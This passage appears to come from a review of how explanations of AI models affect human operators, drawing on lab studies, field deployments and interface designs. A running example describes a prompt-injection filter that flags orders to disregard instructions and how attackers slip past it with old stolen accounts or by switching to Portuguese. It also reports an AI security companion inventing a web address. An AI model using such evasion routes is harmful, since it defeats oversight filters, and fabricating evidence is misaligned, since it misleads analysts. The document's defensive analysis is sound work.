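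SHAP charts also lay out visible parts, and Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether they create the same illusion. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers, none of them technical users. Participants explored a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations for single predictions and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood it, but rated their understanding lower when the researchers examined it and they had to apply it.

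The support team's two-feature filter, for example, raises an alert only if a prompt contains an order to disregard instructions and comes from a new account. Every alert therefore has the same score, 0.70, and the same SHAP chart, with 0.35 for the order and 0.25 for the new account. After seeing fifty identical charts, an analyst may feel quite sure of how the filter works.

But if someone asks about the same prompt from an old account, the analyst may subtract the 0.25 and wrongly answer that it would still raise an alert. Leaky explanations make this kind of mistake more likely. The analyst has never seen such a case, because the display explains only alerts. The chart also looks complete, because the bars add up exactly to the score.

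Asking people whether they understand a display is a poor way to find out whether they do. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people explanations of loan decisions and tested whether they could tell, for instance, which feature mattered most. People's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of only 0.33 with their test scores, so the ratings accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in scores.

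A fall in someone's self-rating doesn't show that their decisions will improve, since it may only make them hesitate. But if a team asks its analysts to predict what the filter will do with a few altered prompts, and then runs those prompts, both the team and the analysts will learn who has misunderstood the filter.

### Fluent wording

Many products now use a language model to turn charts into sentences. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how such text affects people's impressions in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* They showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps, including SHAP and LIME displays, from areas such as credit, medicine and manufacturing. Everyone saw each display once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text described the model's purpose, explained how to read the display, interpreted the case and gave an analogy.

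People rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction:

| | Display alone | Display with text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both gains were highly significant, and perceived understanding rose for all seven displays. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts written by GPT-4o gave similar results. But Truss and colleagues did not measure whether participants understood correctly, could spot a wrong prediction, or would have followed one.

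Nearly all of the gain in trust went together with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the text helped people understand the display or that a logical-sounding explanation gave them the illusion of understanding it.

Some of the text probably did help. The text for a heat map of a circuit board explained that yellow areas had influenced the model most, and that the map did not show why the anomaly had occurred or what type of defect it was. Many people wouldn't know this from the colours alone.

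Other parts gave people a reason to trust the system without explaining anything about the case. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to include accuracy improvements from earlier studies where available, so the circuit-board text ended by saying that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faulty and sound boards. Perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this display, more than for any other, although an inspector learns nothing about the board on the screen from a past success rate.

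The time people took also suggests that they may not have read the text carefully. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the circuit-board text is about 200 words long. The text may have saved them time in understanding the chart, or many people may have skimmed it and felt better informed anyway.

Truss and colleagues compared text with no text, so their result combines the effects of fluency, the presence of an explanation, and whatever people actually learned. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same information in polished and in clumsy wording.

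Sieker, Junker and colleagues (*The Illusion of Competence*, 2024) also had no such comparison, but they knew when the system was wrong. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in plain language. For half of the items, the systems received the picture in grey while the participants saw it in colour. The researchers kept only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another eighty also saw the explanations. Both groups rated the system's abilities from 1 to 5.

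People who saw the reasons rated every ability higher, even on the items where all the answers were wrong. The researchers had expected the reasons to expose the fault. Average ratings of overall competence ranged across systems from 1.60 to 1.91 without reasons and from 1.88 to 2.21 with them. Ratings for recognising colours also rose, from 1.69–1.84 to 1.93–2.36, although the systems had received no colour information. One system wrongly answered that a summer scene showed autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", apparently guessing the colour of the trees.

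These ratings are all well below the middle of the scale, so people weren't completely fooled. Some of the higher ratings may be fair, because a reason that correctly mentions a cylinder is some evidence that the system recognises shapes. The rise for colours can't be fair, because the system could not see colours. People gave it some credit for seeing them when a fluent reason described them.

### A smooth account of bad data

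A fluent narrative can also be faithful to the model and still mislead, if the model's inputs are wrong. Lukassen and colleagues tested this in their last experiment, again with language models as readers. They made a second version of each of the 60 weeks, with earlier electricity use altered to be unusually low for cold weeks and unusually high for warm ones. The forecasting model then produced forecasts and SHAP values from these false inputs, and the language models wrote narratives about them as if they made sense. The readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable:

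| | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks judged reliable | 95% | 98% |
| Altered weeks judged unreliable | 30% | 15% |

With the narrative, the readers caught only half as many of the altered weeks. This effect on their decisions is the clearest in the study. Their reported confidence hardly differed.

The readers gave fewer warnings when they had the narrative, but it doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. About 90% of their warnings were about altered weeks, compared with about 86% without the narrative. In effect, the narrative raised the threshold at which they became suspicious.

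Overall accuracy could easily hide such a change. If 2% of weeks had false inputs, the readers would be right 93.7% of the time without the narrative and 96.7% of the time with it. A vendor could truthfully report higher accuracy even though the readers now missed 85% of the bad forecasts instead of 70%. (The small gain on normal weeks was not statistically significant, so there may be no real improvement to report.)

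Something similar could happen to the support team if a broken data feed reported the age of every account as zero. A narrative might then read, "The account was created today, which strongly increased the score." This would accurately describe what the filter computed, but analysts who read it would have less reason to check the account's history than if they had seen only a score. No one has yet tested whether people would react as the language models did. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between how good a narrative sounds and how useful it is may be larger in people, but their experiments can't show this.

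### What simplification leaves out

Any explanation that an operator can absorb in a couple of minutes has to leave out most of the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that an explanation of an opaque model can't always be both perfectly faithful and complete, because it would then be the same as the model. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't make explanations useless. Drivers can navigate by a road map that leaves out nearly everything about the landscape. Omissions become a problem when they matter for a case that the operator has to judge.

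In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested when this happens. They trained small transformers to supply the right closing bracket in a row of nested brackets, much as Wen and colleagues did. They then simplified the query and key vectors, which the model uses to compute its attention weights. One method kept only the few combinations of numbers in these vectors that varied most across 1,000 rows from the training data. They could then compare the simplified model directly with the original.

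With as few as four such combinations, the stand-in matched the model's answers nearly 100% of the time on rows with familiar nesting patterns. On new patterns, the model was still almost always right, but the stand-in often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the stand-in would have underestimated the model's accuracy on new patterns.

Another simplification, in which the researchers made the head put all its attention on the position with the highest weight, had the opposite fault. This stand-in matched the original model even on new patterns, but not on rows with deeper nesting than any in training. On those rows, the original got only about 75% right and the stand-in did slightly better. A person who relied on the stand-in would therefore have overestimated the model's accuracy on the rows where the model was weakest.

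Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was small for spaces and common keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier. In the worst case, simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and 61% in an unfamiliar language. Java code with unusually deep nesting showed no clear gap, so agreement does not always fall on new data.

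A likely reason for the failures is that this kind of simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample used to build it. It loses any feature that hardly varies in that sample, even if the model depends on that feature when the data change.

These were small models, and the stand-ins were tools for researchers, not displays for operators, but the same thing can happen with a one-line summary. Suppose the support team's screen describes the two-feature filter with the sentence "The filter flags orders to disregard instructions." On a typical day, 200 of the 10,000 prompts contain such an order, and 196 of those come from new accounts. The filter flags the 196 and passes the other 4, so the summary is right about 9,996 prompts, or 99.96%.

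Then attackers start using stolen accounts that are several years old, and 100 of the 200 orders now come from old accounts. The filter gives each of these a score of 0.30 and lets it through, while analysts who remember the summary believe the filter is stopping them all. The summary still agrees with the filter on 99% of prompts, because most prompts contain no order. A vendor's claim that an explanation is "99% faithful" means little unless the vendor states which prompts it tested. The team would need the figure for prompts that contain an order, where agreement has fallen from 98% to 50%.

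### When falling trust is a success

Higher trust is a benefit of explanations only if the model deserves more trust than people gave it before. If an explanation lets people see that a model is bad, their trust should fall. However, vendors often present higher trust as a benefit of explanations.

Kaufman and colleagues tested this with a biased model that recommended whether to grant loans. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Across all their surveys, 818 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw the model's recommendations for seven applicants, with an explanation of each recommendation. They answered questions about what the explanations showed, whether the model was fair and how much they trusted it.

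In the first group of surveys, which compared six existing displays, people who understood the explanations better tended to trust the model less. The correlation was modest (−0.28), and perceived bias accounted for nearly all of it. People understood the explanations much better when the display stated the direction and size of each feature's effect than when they had to infer them. People trusted the model most when they saw curves for single features, which they understood far less well than the bar charts from SHAP and LIME.

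Because a correlation can't show what causes what, Kaufman and colleagues followed up with three controlled comparisons. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, which can be read in the same way as Hedges' *g*:

| What the researchers changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added exact values to the single-feature curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one, with the same type of display | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
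| Kept the biased model but used a display that made the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the top row, people understood the biased model better and trusted it less, as they should after a good explanation. A vendor who measured only trust would have judged the improved display a failure.

Trust rose in both of the other rows. In the middle row, the model had become fairer, so the added trust was justified. People in the bottom row trusted the model more only because the display had changed, though it was as biased as before. They still answered the comprehension questions about as well, so good scores would not have revealed that their added trust was unjustified.

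Trust can also fall for poor reasons. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory only because sex and age were among its inputs. People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to make a decision about their own loan that they would welcome or accept. This effect, 1.26, was far larger than that of any change to the display. A support analyst is not the subject of a filter's decisions, but may well trust the filter more if its alerts usually confirm what the analyst already suspected.

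For an operator, lower trust is useful only where the model is weak. Suppose an explanation shows the support team that the filter treats ordinary Portuguese questions as suspicious. The explanation has worked if the analysts start checking alerts on Portuguese prompts more carefully and report the fault to the builder. But if they stop trusting the filter altogether, they will also dismiss some of the 95 attacks it catches each day.

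## What has happened in real workplaces?

In most experiments on reliance, participants know only what the researchers show them, and their mistakes harm nobody. Operators at work can look up records and ask colleagues, and they have to answer for their decisions. Few studies examine these operators. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI tools that sort security alerts and found evidence from real use in only a small subset. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), an older review of explainable machine learning in security, found user studies in only 14% of cases. More detailed accounts exist for child protection, wind power and a university's security team.

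### Child-protection screening and the Sibyl displays

When someone in the United States reports that a child may be abused or neglected, social workers called screeners decide whether to send an investigator. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. A model used 461 features, such as the child's age and earlier reports about the family, to predict how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. Screeners saw the result as a score from 1 to 20.

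The child welfare screeners work in teams and spend five to ten minutes on a case. They spend much of this time listing what makes abuse more or less likely, then discuss the case for a minute or two and decide. Zytek and colleagues first gave three teams some old cases with the score but no explanation. The teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their own judgement. They were also unsure how to use it, because it predicts removal from home, not whether a report needs investigating. But one team said a high score had made them look again at the family's history.

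Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays, together called Sibyl, and asked the screeners about them. In a formal study, 13 screeners used four of the displays in 73 case reviews:

| Display | Screeners' first reaction | Case reviews in which they found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars for the current case | The most interesting of the five | 91.8% |
| Charts of past cases with the same score | Too much information during a decision | 20.5% |
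| "Sandbox" for changing values and rescoring | People might think it showed real causes | 16.4% |
| Ranking of features by overall importance | Clear, but better suited to training | 0% |
| Similar past cases | Could lead to poor decisions | Not tested |

Some screeners had asked to see similar past cases, but when they saw the design, they objected that their profession discourages basing decisions on cases that merely seem similar, because doing so can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The outcome in those past cases was often the agency's own decision. If the agency had removed children from a certain kind of family too readily, those removals would make the next one look justified. The program also gave every feature equal weight in its search, so two children could match on many minor details but differ in the one that mattered. County officials thought the display could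 help them review odd predictions afterwards, but Zytek and colleagues left it out of the decision-making tool.

### Why readable feature names mattered

The model only added up weighted features, which many researchers would call easy to interpret. Screeners still struggled with its explanations, mostly because of how the display named the features. In machine learning, a "positive contribution" raises the score, but screeners see a higher score as bad. Zytek and colleagues therefore used "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms screeners already used. The team also replaced entries such as "Child has siblings: False" with "Child does not have siblings".

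The model used age several times, once as a number and again as a yes-or-no feature for each age group. The chart could therefore show a long bar for an age group and almost no bar for age itself. In the sandbox, a user could create a child who was both two years old and under one. Zytek and colleagues merged these features into one and added up their contributions, which simplified the chart without changing the total because SHAP contributions are additive. They also cut the list from more than 400 features to the ten with the largest contributions, with a button to show the rest.

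Better wording can't fix every odd feature. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents appeared as a large protective factor, "which I can't imagine is protective." Zytek and colleagues conclude that screeners mainly wanted explanations with information about the case and had little interest in how the model worked, which is understandable when they have ten minutes per case. But if the bar for missing birth dates accurately showed their effect on the model's output, removing it would hide a possible fault in the model.

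The study measured whether the displays seemed helpful, not whether they improved the screeners' decisions. To protect privacy, it paired synthetic feature values with real descriptions of the alleged abuse, so the two could conflict. Screeners most often said they trusted a score because it agreed with their own judgement, but trusting scores for that reason does little to help them catch their own mistakes.

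Zytek and colleagues also tested the displays on 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience. The scientists said they used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of their case reviews, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. Experiments with lay people may therefore exaggerate how readily experts defer to a model.

### What call workers did when the score was wrong

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar score in August 2016. A fault in the database queries wrongly set some of the model's inputs to zero, so call workers saw incorrect scores without knowing it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

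Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and workers did not follow the rest blindly. If they had, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often. Instead, among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, the screen labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Lower down the scale, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high. Workers may have been more willing to risk an unnecessary visit than to miss an abused child, and the need for approval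 made the highest scores harder to override.

The workers did use the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of cases that warranted the mandatory label, up from 58% of equivalent cases beforehand, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they also heard details of the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had learned to screen cases before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people trained with the tool would do as well.

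The workers could have produced the same pattern without noticing that any score was wrong, by forming an opinion from the call and the records and giving the score only some weight. That still protects children from a faulty score, but it wouldn't help if the records themselves were wrong.

The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked what investigators found. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, although nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases they closed.

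The workers' screen showed neither an explanation nor any of the inputs. If it had shown the inputs, someone might have noticed a zero beside a family with a long history. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a neat summary might equally have persuaded workers not to open the records, and so to miss more of the errors. It is impossible to tell from the data which would have happened.

### A trial of a score without an explanation

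*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether such a score helps children. The trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county, probably the one where Zytek and colleagues had worked. For 17 months from November 2020, screening teams could see the risk score for some households but not others. The teams knew what kind of information the model used, but they got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

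Grimon and Mills then found in hospital records that children in the group with scores had 21% fewer visits for injuries, although a difference this large could arise by chance (p = 0.068). On an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, these children did better by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). The score probably helped, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

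The teams investigated about as many children as before, and no more of those with high scores, so the score didn't help by making teams follow it. Notes from their meetings suggest that it summed up the family's history, which left the teams more attention for what the model didn't know. For instance, the model had no access to the current allegation, and the teams discussed how the family's circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the model would have done alone, but they had to calculate this because the trial had no group in which the model decided.

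The trial therefore gives some evidence that a score alone can improve experts' decisions. It did not test whether Sibyl's displays would have added anything.

### Wind turbines

Zytek, Wang and colleagues adapted Sibyl for the energy company Iberdrola (*Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, 2023). A classifier used about 1,400 features, including temperatures and vibration readings, to predict whether a turbine's brake pad would fail within a given period. Sending technicians up a turbine is expensive and can be dangerous, so staff need to decide which warnings justify a visit.

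Several teams share that decision. A monitoring team with data science experience looks at the model's output first and summarizes it, for example by writing that a brake pad will probably fail because the brake caliper is getting hotter. The operations and maintenance team reads the summary, decides what to do, and tells the wind farm staff if the risk is serious. The people who decide therefore depend on what their colleagues chose to include. Most laboratory experiments leave this step out and put one person in front of one screen.

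The turbine staff also asked to see similar past cases, and this time Zytek and colleagues included the display. This makes sense because a brake pad's wear doesn't depend on engineers' opinions, so its history is better evidence than child protection records, which reflect the agency's own decisions. But if technicians replaced a pad early, nobody can know whether it would have failed. The staff also wanted to compare the same turbine at different times to see which readings had changed between a normal prediction and a warning.

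Zytek and colleagues planned to measure the system's effect on the company's work over one to three months and compare the results with similar periods in the past. Brake pads fail only about once a month across all the turbines, so a three-month test would include about three failures. Even if the displays made no difference, about one such period in five would have one failure or none. Zytek and colleagues therefore favoured counting the share of warnings that the maintenance team investigated further. That share is easier to measure, but it would also rise if the explanations persuaded the team to investigate healthy turbines.

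Later work from the project has focused on usability. Pan (2025) reports that case studies with Iberdrola's data revealed a "sub-optimal user experience" in Zephyr, a related framework for turbine maintenance. Zytek (2025), in *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, describes a simulated case study in which participants spent most of their time on individual predictions and summaries of predictions. The thesis lists a formal evaluation in deployment as future work, so it does not show whether the displays prevent failures or unnecessary visits.

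### An AI companion for security analysts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analysts used on live alerts in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during a 14-month study and built a "companion" based on a language model. The companion looked up each alert in the centre's logs and outside databases, then drafted a report that classified the alert as benign, uncertain or malicious. Analysts made the final decision and signed the report.

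The first version of the companion presented its search results as text. Analysts would not accept these results even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In four weeks, they used the companion on only three alerts. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the results came from. A separate program took the screenshots, and the language model could write only text, so the model could not have invented them. Analysts had always attached such screenshots to their own reports.

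Use of the tool rose to 48% of all alerts over the last four weeks of the recorded period. The screenshots let analysts check a result without repeating the search, but they may not explain the whole increase, because the layout of the reports and the analysts' familiarity with the tool also changed.

Banstola and colleagues examined 108 alerts handled by six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100 of them. Their published counts imply the following:

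| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed a third of the verdicts, often because they had information that the companion lacked. Of the 26 "uncertain" alerts that they closed as benign, 15 concerned the same kind of network tunnel, which might look suspicious elsewhere but which students at this university often set up. In another case, the companion treated a malware sample mentioned in an alert's background notes as one found on the computer. It also once made up a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered the error by asking where the address had come from.

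These corrections show that the analysts did not accept every verdict, but 34 of the 36 changes made the verdict less serious, and the analysts never changed a benign one. All 38 benign verdicts may have been right. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, an analyst who accepted every benign verdict would nearly always be right, but would miss any attack the companion had missed. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts repeat the investigations, so they can't say whether any attacks were missed this way.

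The conditions also encouraged caution, because the companion was not officially approved and analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues recognise that trust might change if the centre adopted it formally. The managers had also given access only to more experienced analysts. Towards the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

The researchers who built the companion also wrote the account of its success, and they worked alongside the people they studied. They acknowledge the risk of bias and rely partly on system logs and filed reports, which are less prone to bias than interviews. Still, colleagues may be reluctant to criticise a tool in front of its makers.

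### What a comparison group would add

Field studies can show how workload, outside knowledge and accountability affect the use of a display. Screeners had no time for charts of the whole model, and call workers could consult records that the tool had misread. Accountability even affected the wording of the security reports. On 26 alerts, analysts deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report under their own names. An experiment that only asked analysts to click "benign" or "malicious" would not have recorded these deletions.

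It is hard to tell what a display changed without a comparison group. In Allegheny County, 18% of investigations led to a new case before the county introduced the tool and 21% afterwards. The tool's score may have caused the increase, but so might a change in the calls or in how readily investigators opened cases.

The security study has a similar problem, because its estimated time saving of 30% to 50% depends largely on what analysts remembered and believed. Nobody timed them without the companion, and they chose which alerts to give it. One of the two heaviest users closed alerts in a median of 9.9 minutes with the companion, having estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The other took a median of 7.6 minutes, having estimated about 15. The third user took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 minutes for routine alerts and 20 to 30 for complex ones.

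Grimon and Mills show that random assignment is possible even where mistakes can harm children. The same method could test an explanation, by showing the score for every household and the reasons for a random half. But an explanation would probably add less than the score did. To detect an effect half as large with the same certainty, researchers would need about four times as many children. That is nearly 19,000, which would take that county more than five years. A security team that handles hundreds of alerts a day could get an answer much sooner, as long as someone who hadn't seen the explanations checked a sample of the closed alerts.

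## Which designs help operators spot errors?

### Making people decide first

People who have seen a model's verdict may find it hard to judge the case independently. Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Research on using these features with AI advice largely goes back to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

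In one experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In others, they had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

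| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of people who followed the AI when it was wrong from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing makes people rely less on correct advice.

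If the support team's analysts changed in the same way, they would dismiss about 38 more of the day's 198 false alarms, but also about five more of its 95 real attacks. The change is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about eight false alarms.

The forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the quickest may work as well as the rest. With 293 alerts a day, a 30-second wait on each would take nearly two and a half hours, while a quick first judgement, at perhaps five seconds each, would take about 25 minutes. Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a 5-point scale) but no more mentally demanding.

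Later results are mixed. de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

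A gentler kind of forcing shows only part of the explanation, so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar, and reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions worked better than no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. This fits the maze experiments, since a complete path is easier to check for walls than half a path.

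### Uncertainty and abstention

With a calibrated score, people can check doubtful cases more carefully and spend less time on the rest. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether they would use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. People chose to use the verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. The stated certainty influenced them even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels. An uncalibrated score could mislead analysts in the same way.

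Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help. People used wrong verdicts 32% of the time when a text explained the AI's uncertainty, 39% when it justified the verdict, and 36% when it only restated the verdict and the certainty. These differences were not significant, and some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing.

A system can also abstain, which means withholding its advice on some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested abstention on personal finance decisions. When the AI advised on only some decisions, people who saw themselves as experts accepted more of the advice they got, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own judgement. Other people tended to accept less of the advice they got.

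The AI in this experiment abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. Accepting more alerts from a filter that is wrong on two out of three could easily do harm. Somebody also has to decide whether each prompt goes through, so a prompt filter that abstained would have to send the prompt to an analyst without a verdict. This takes up the analyst's time, but gives the team an independent judgement to compare with the filter's score.

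### Matching the signal to the costs of mistakes

Even a well-calibrated probability isn't enough to decide what to do, because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Dismissing the alert has an expected cost of *pM*, and pursuing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Pursuing it is therefore better when

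*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose an alert display that uses this threshold. If a missed attack is considered ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

They compared three interfaces on a public set of network traffic records, but only in simulation. A program stood in for the analysts and applied a fixed rule to every record. The results for two kinds of model were:

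| Simulated interface | Escalates at | Logistic regression: missed attacks / false alarms | Random forest: missed attacks / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.50 | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score | 0.70 | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score and cost-based advice | 0.09 | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

The third interface had by far the lowest total cost. This is unsurprising, because its much lower threshold catches more attacks and the test counted costs at the same ten-to-one ratio used to set that threshold. The simulation can't show whether analysts would follow the recommendation, or whether those given a raw score would really wait for 0.70. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a 40-person trial as future work.

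They also include a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even if they score below the threshold. The rule could not affect the results of this test, because "highly uncertain" means a score between 0.45 and 0.55, which is already above the threshold of 0.09.

The support team can still use the formula. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an analyst should dismiss an alert only when the probability of an attack is below 1 in 11, or odds of 1 to 10 (0.1). The day's alerts contain 95 attacks and 198 false alarms, so the odds start at about 0.48. To bring them below 0.1, the analyst needs evidence that is about five times as common among false alarms as among attacks. A polite tone probably isn't enough, but three years of ordinary purchases on the account might be, unless attackers are using stolen accounts.

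### Evidence for and against

Warren and colleagues describe evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. People must weigh the evidence themselves, and they see the evidence against the model's likely answer without having to look for it.

The closest thing to a test of this is the adaptive display by Bansal and colleagues. When the model was unsure, the display also showed reasons for the other answer, but this did not significantly improve accuracy.

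There is better evidence that people will read source material if it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents beside each AI verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Written explanations seem to have reduced this checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

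Warren and colleagues conclude that having the documents helped people judge the AI's output. But every group had them, so the study couldn't measure how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without them. Reading the documents also takes time. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, while a support analyst has less than two minutes per alert.

Some participants trusted evidence more if it contained statistics, even though they couldn't see who had produced the statistics. An alert panel should therefore name the source of each piece of evidence, such as "customer database" or "login records".

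### Training on known failures

If a model's errors follow a pattern, analysts can learn the pattern and check cases that fit it more carefully. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In three experiments, people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Warning them that the AI could make errors made them less likely to pick up its bias.

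Analysts learn much less from a warning than from training, though. "The filter makes mistakes" applies equally to every alert, and analysts need to know where the mistakes are. Suppose audits find that 60 of the day's 293 alerts concern Portuguese prompts and only three of those 60 are attacks. Then 5% of Portuguese alerts are correct, compared with 39% of the others.

Analysts probably won't learn such patterns reliably from daily work. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports that people who had worked with biased advice repeated its errors when they later worked without it. Training examples should therefore come from audited cases with known answers. Someone also has to update the examples whenever the builder retrains the filter, or analysts will keep looking for faults that no longer exist. There is also a security risk, because attackers may switch to Portuguese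 if they notice that analysts tend to dismiss those alerts.

### Saying what an explanation cannot support

In the nine-person interviews, people rarely noticed when an explanation couldn't answer their question. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to correct this and tested it on 316 people. The chatbot uses a prepared list of what each explanation method does and its limits to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and displays one that can. For example, if someone looking at a one-feature curve asked which feature matters most, the chatbot would reply that the curve shows how the score responds to one feature, not how much that feature contributed, and then show a SHAP chart.

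Each participant saw either SHAP charts or one-feature curves for a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One group got only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group could question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but offered no other explanation. The third group used the full Navigator. People in both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

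Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of these six that people answered correctly:

| | Explanation and note | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| One-feature curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

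The full Navigator raised scores by 37.0 points for SHAP and 44.2 points for the curves. It raised them by 16.0 and 26.3 points more than stating the limits alone did. All four differences were significant.

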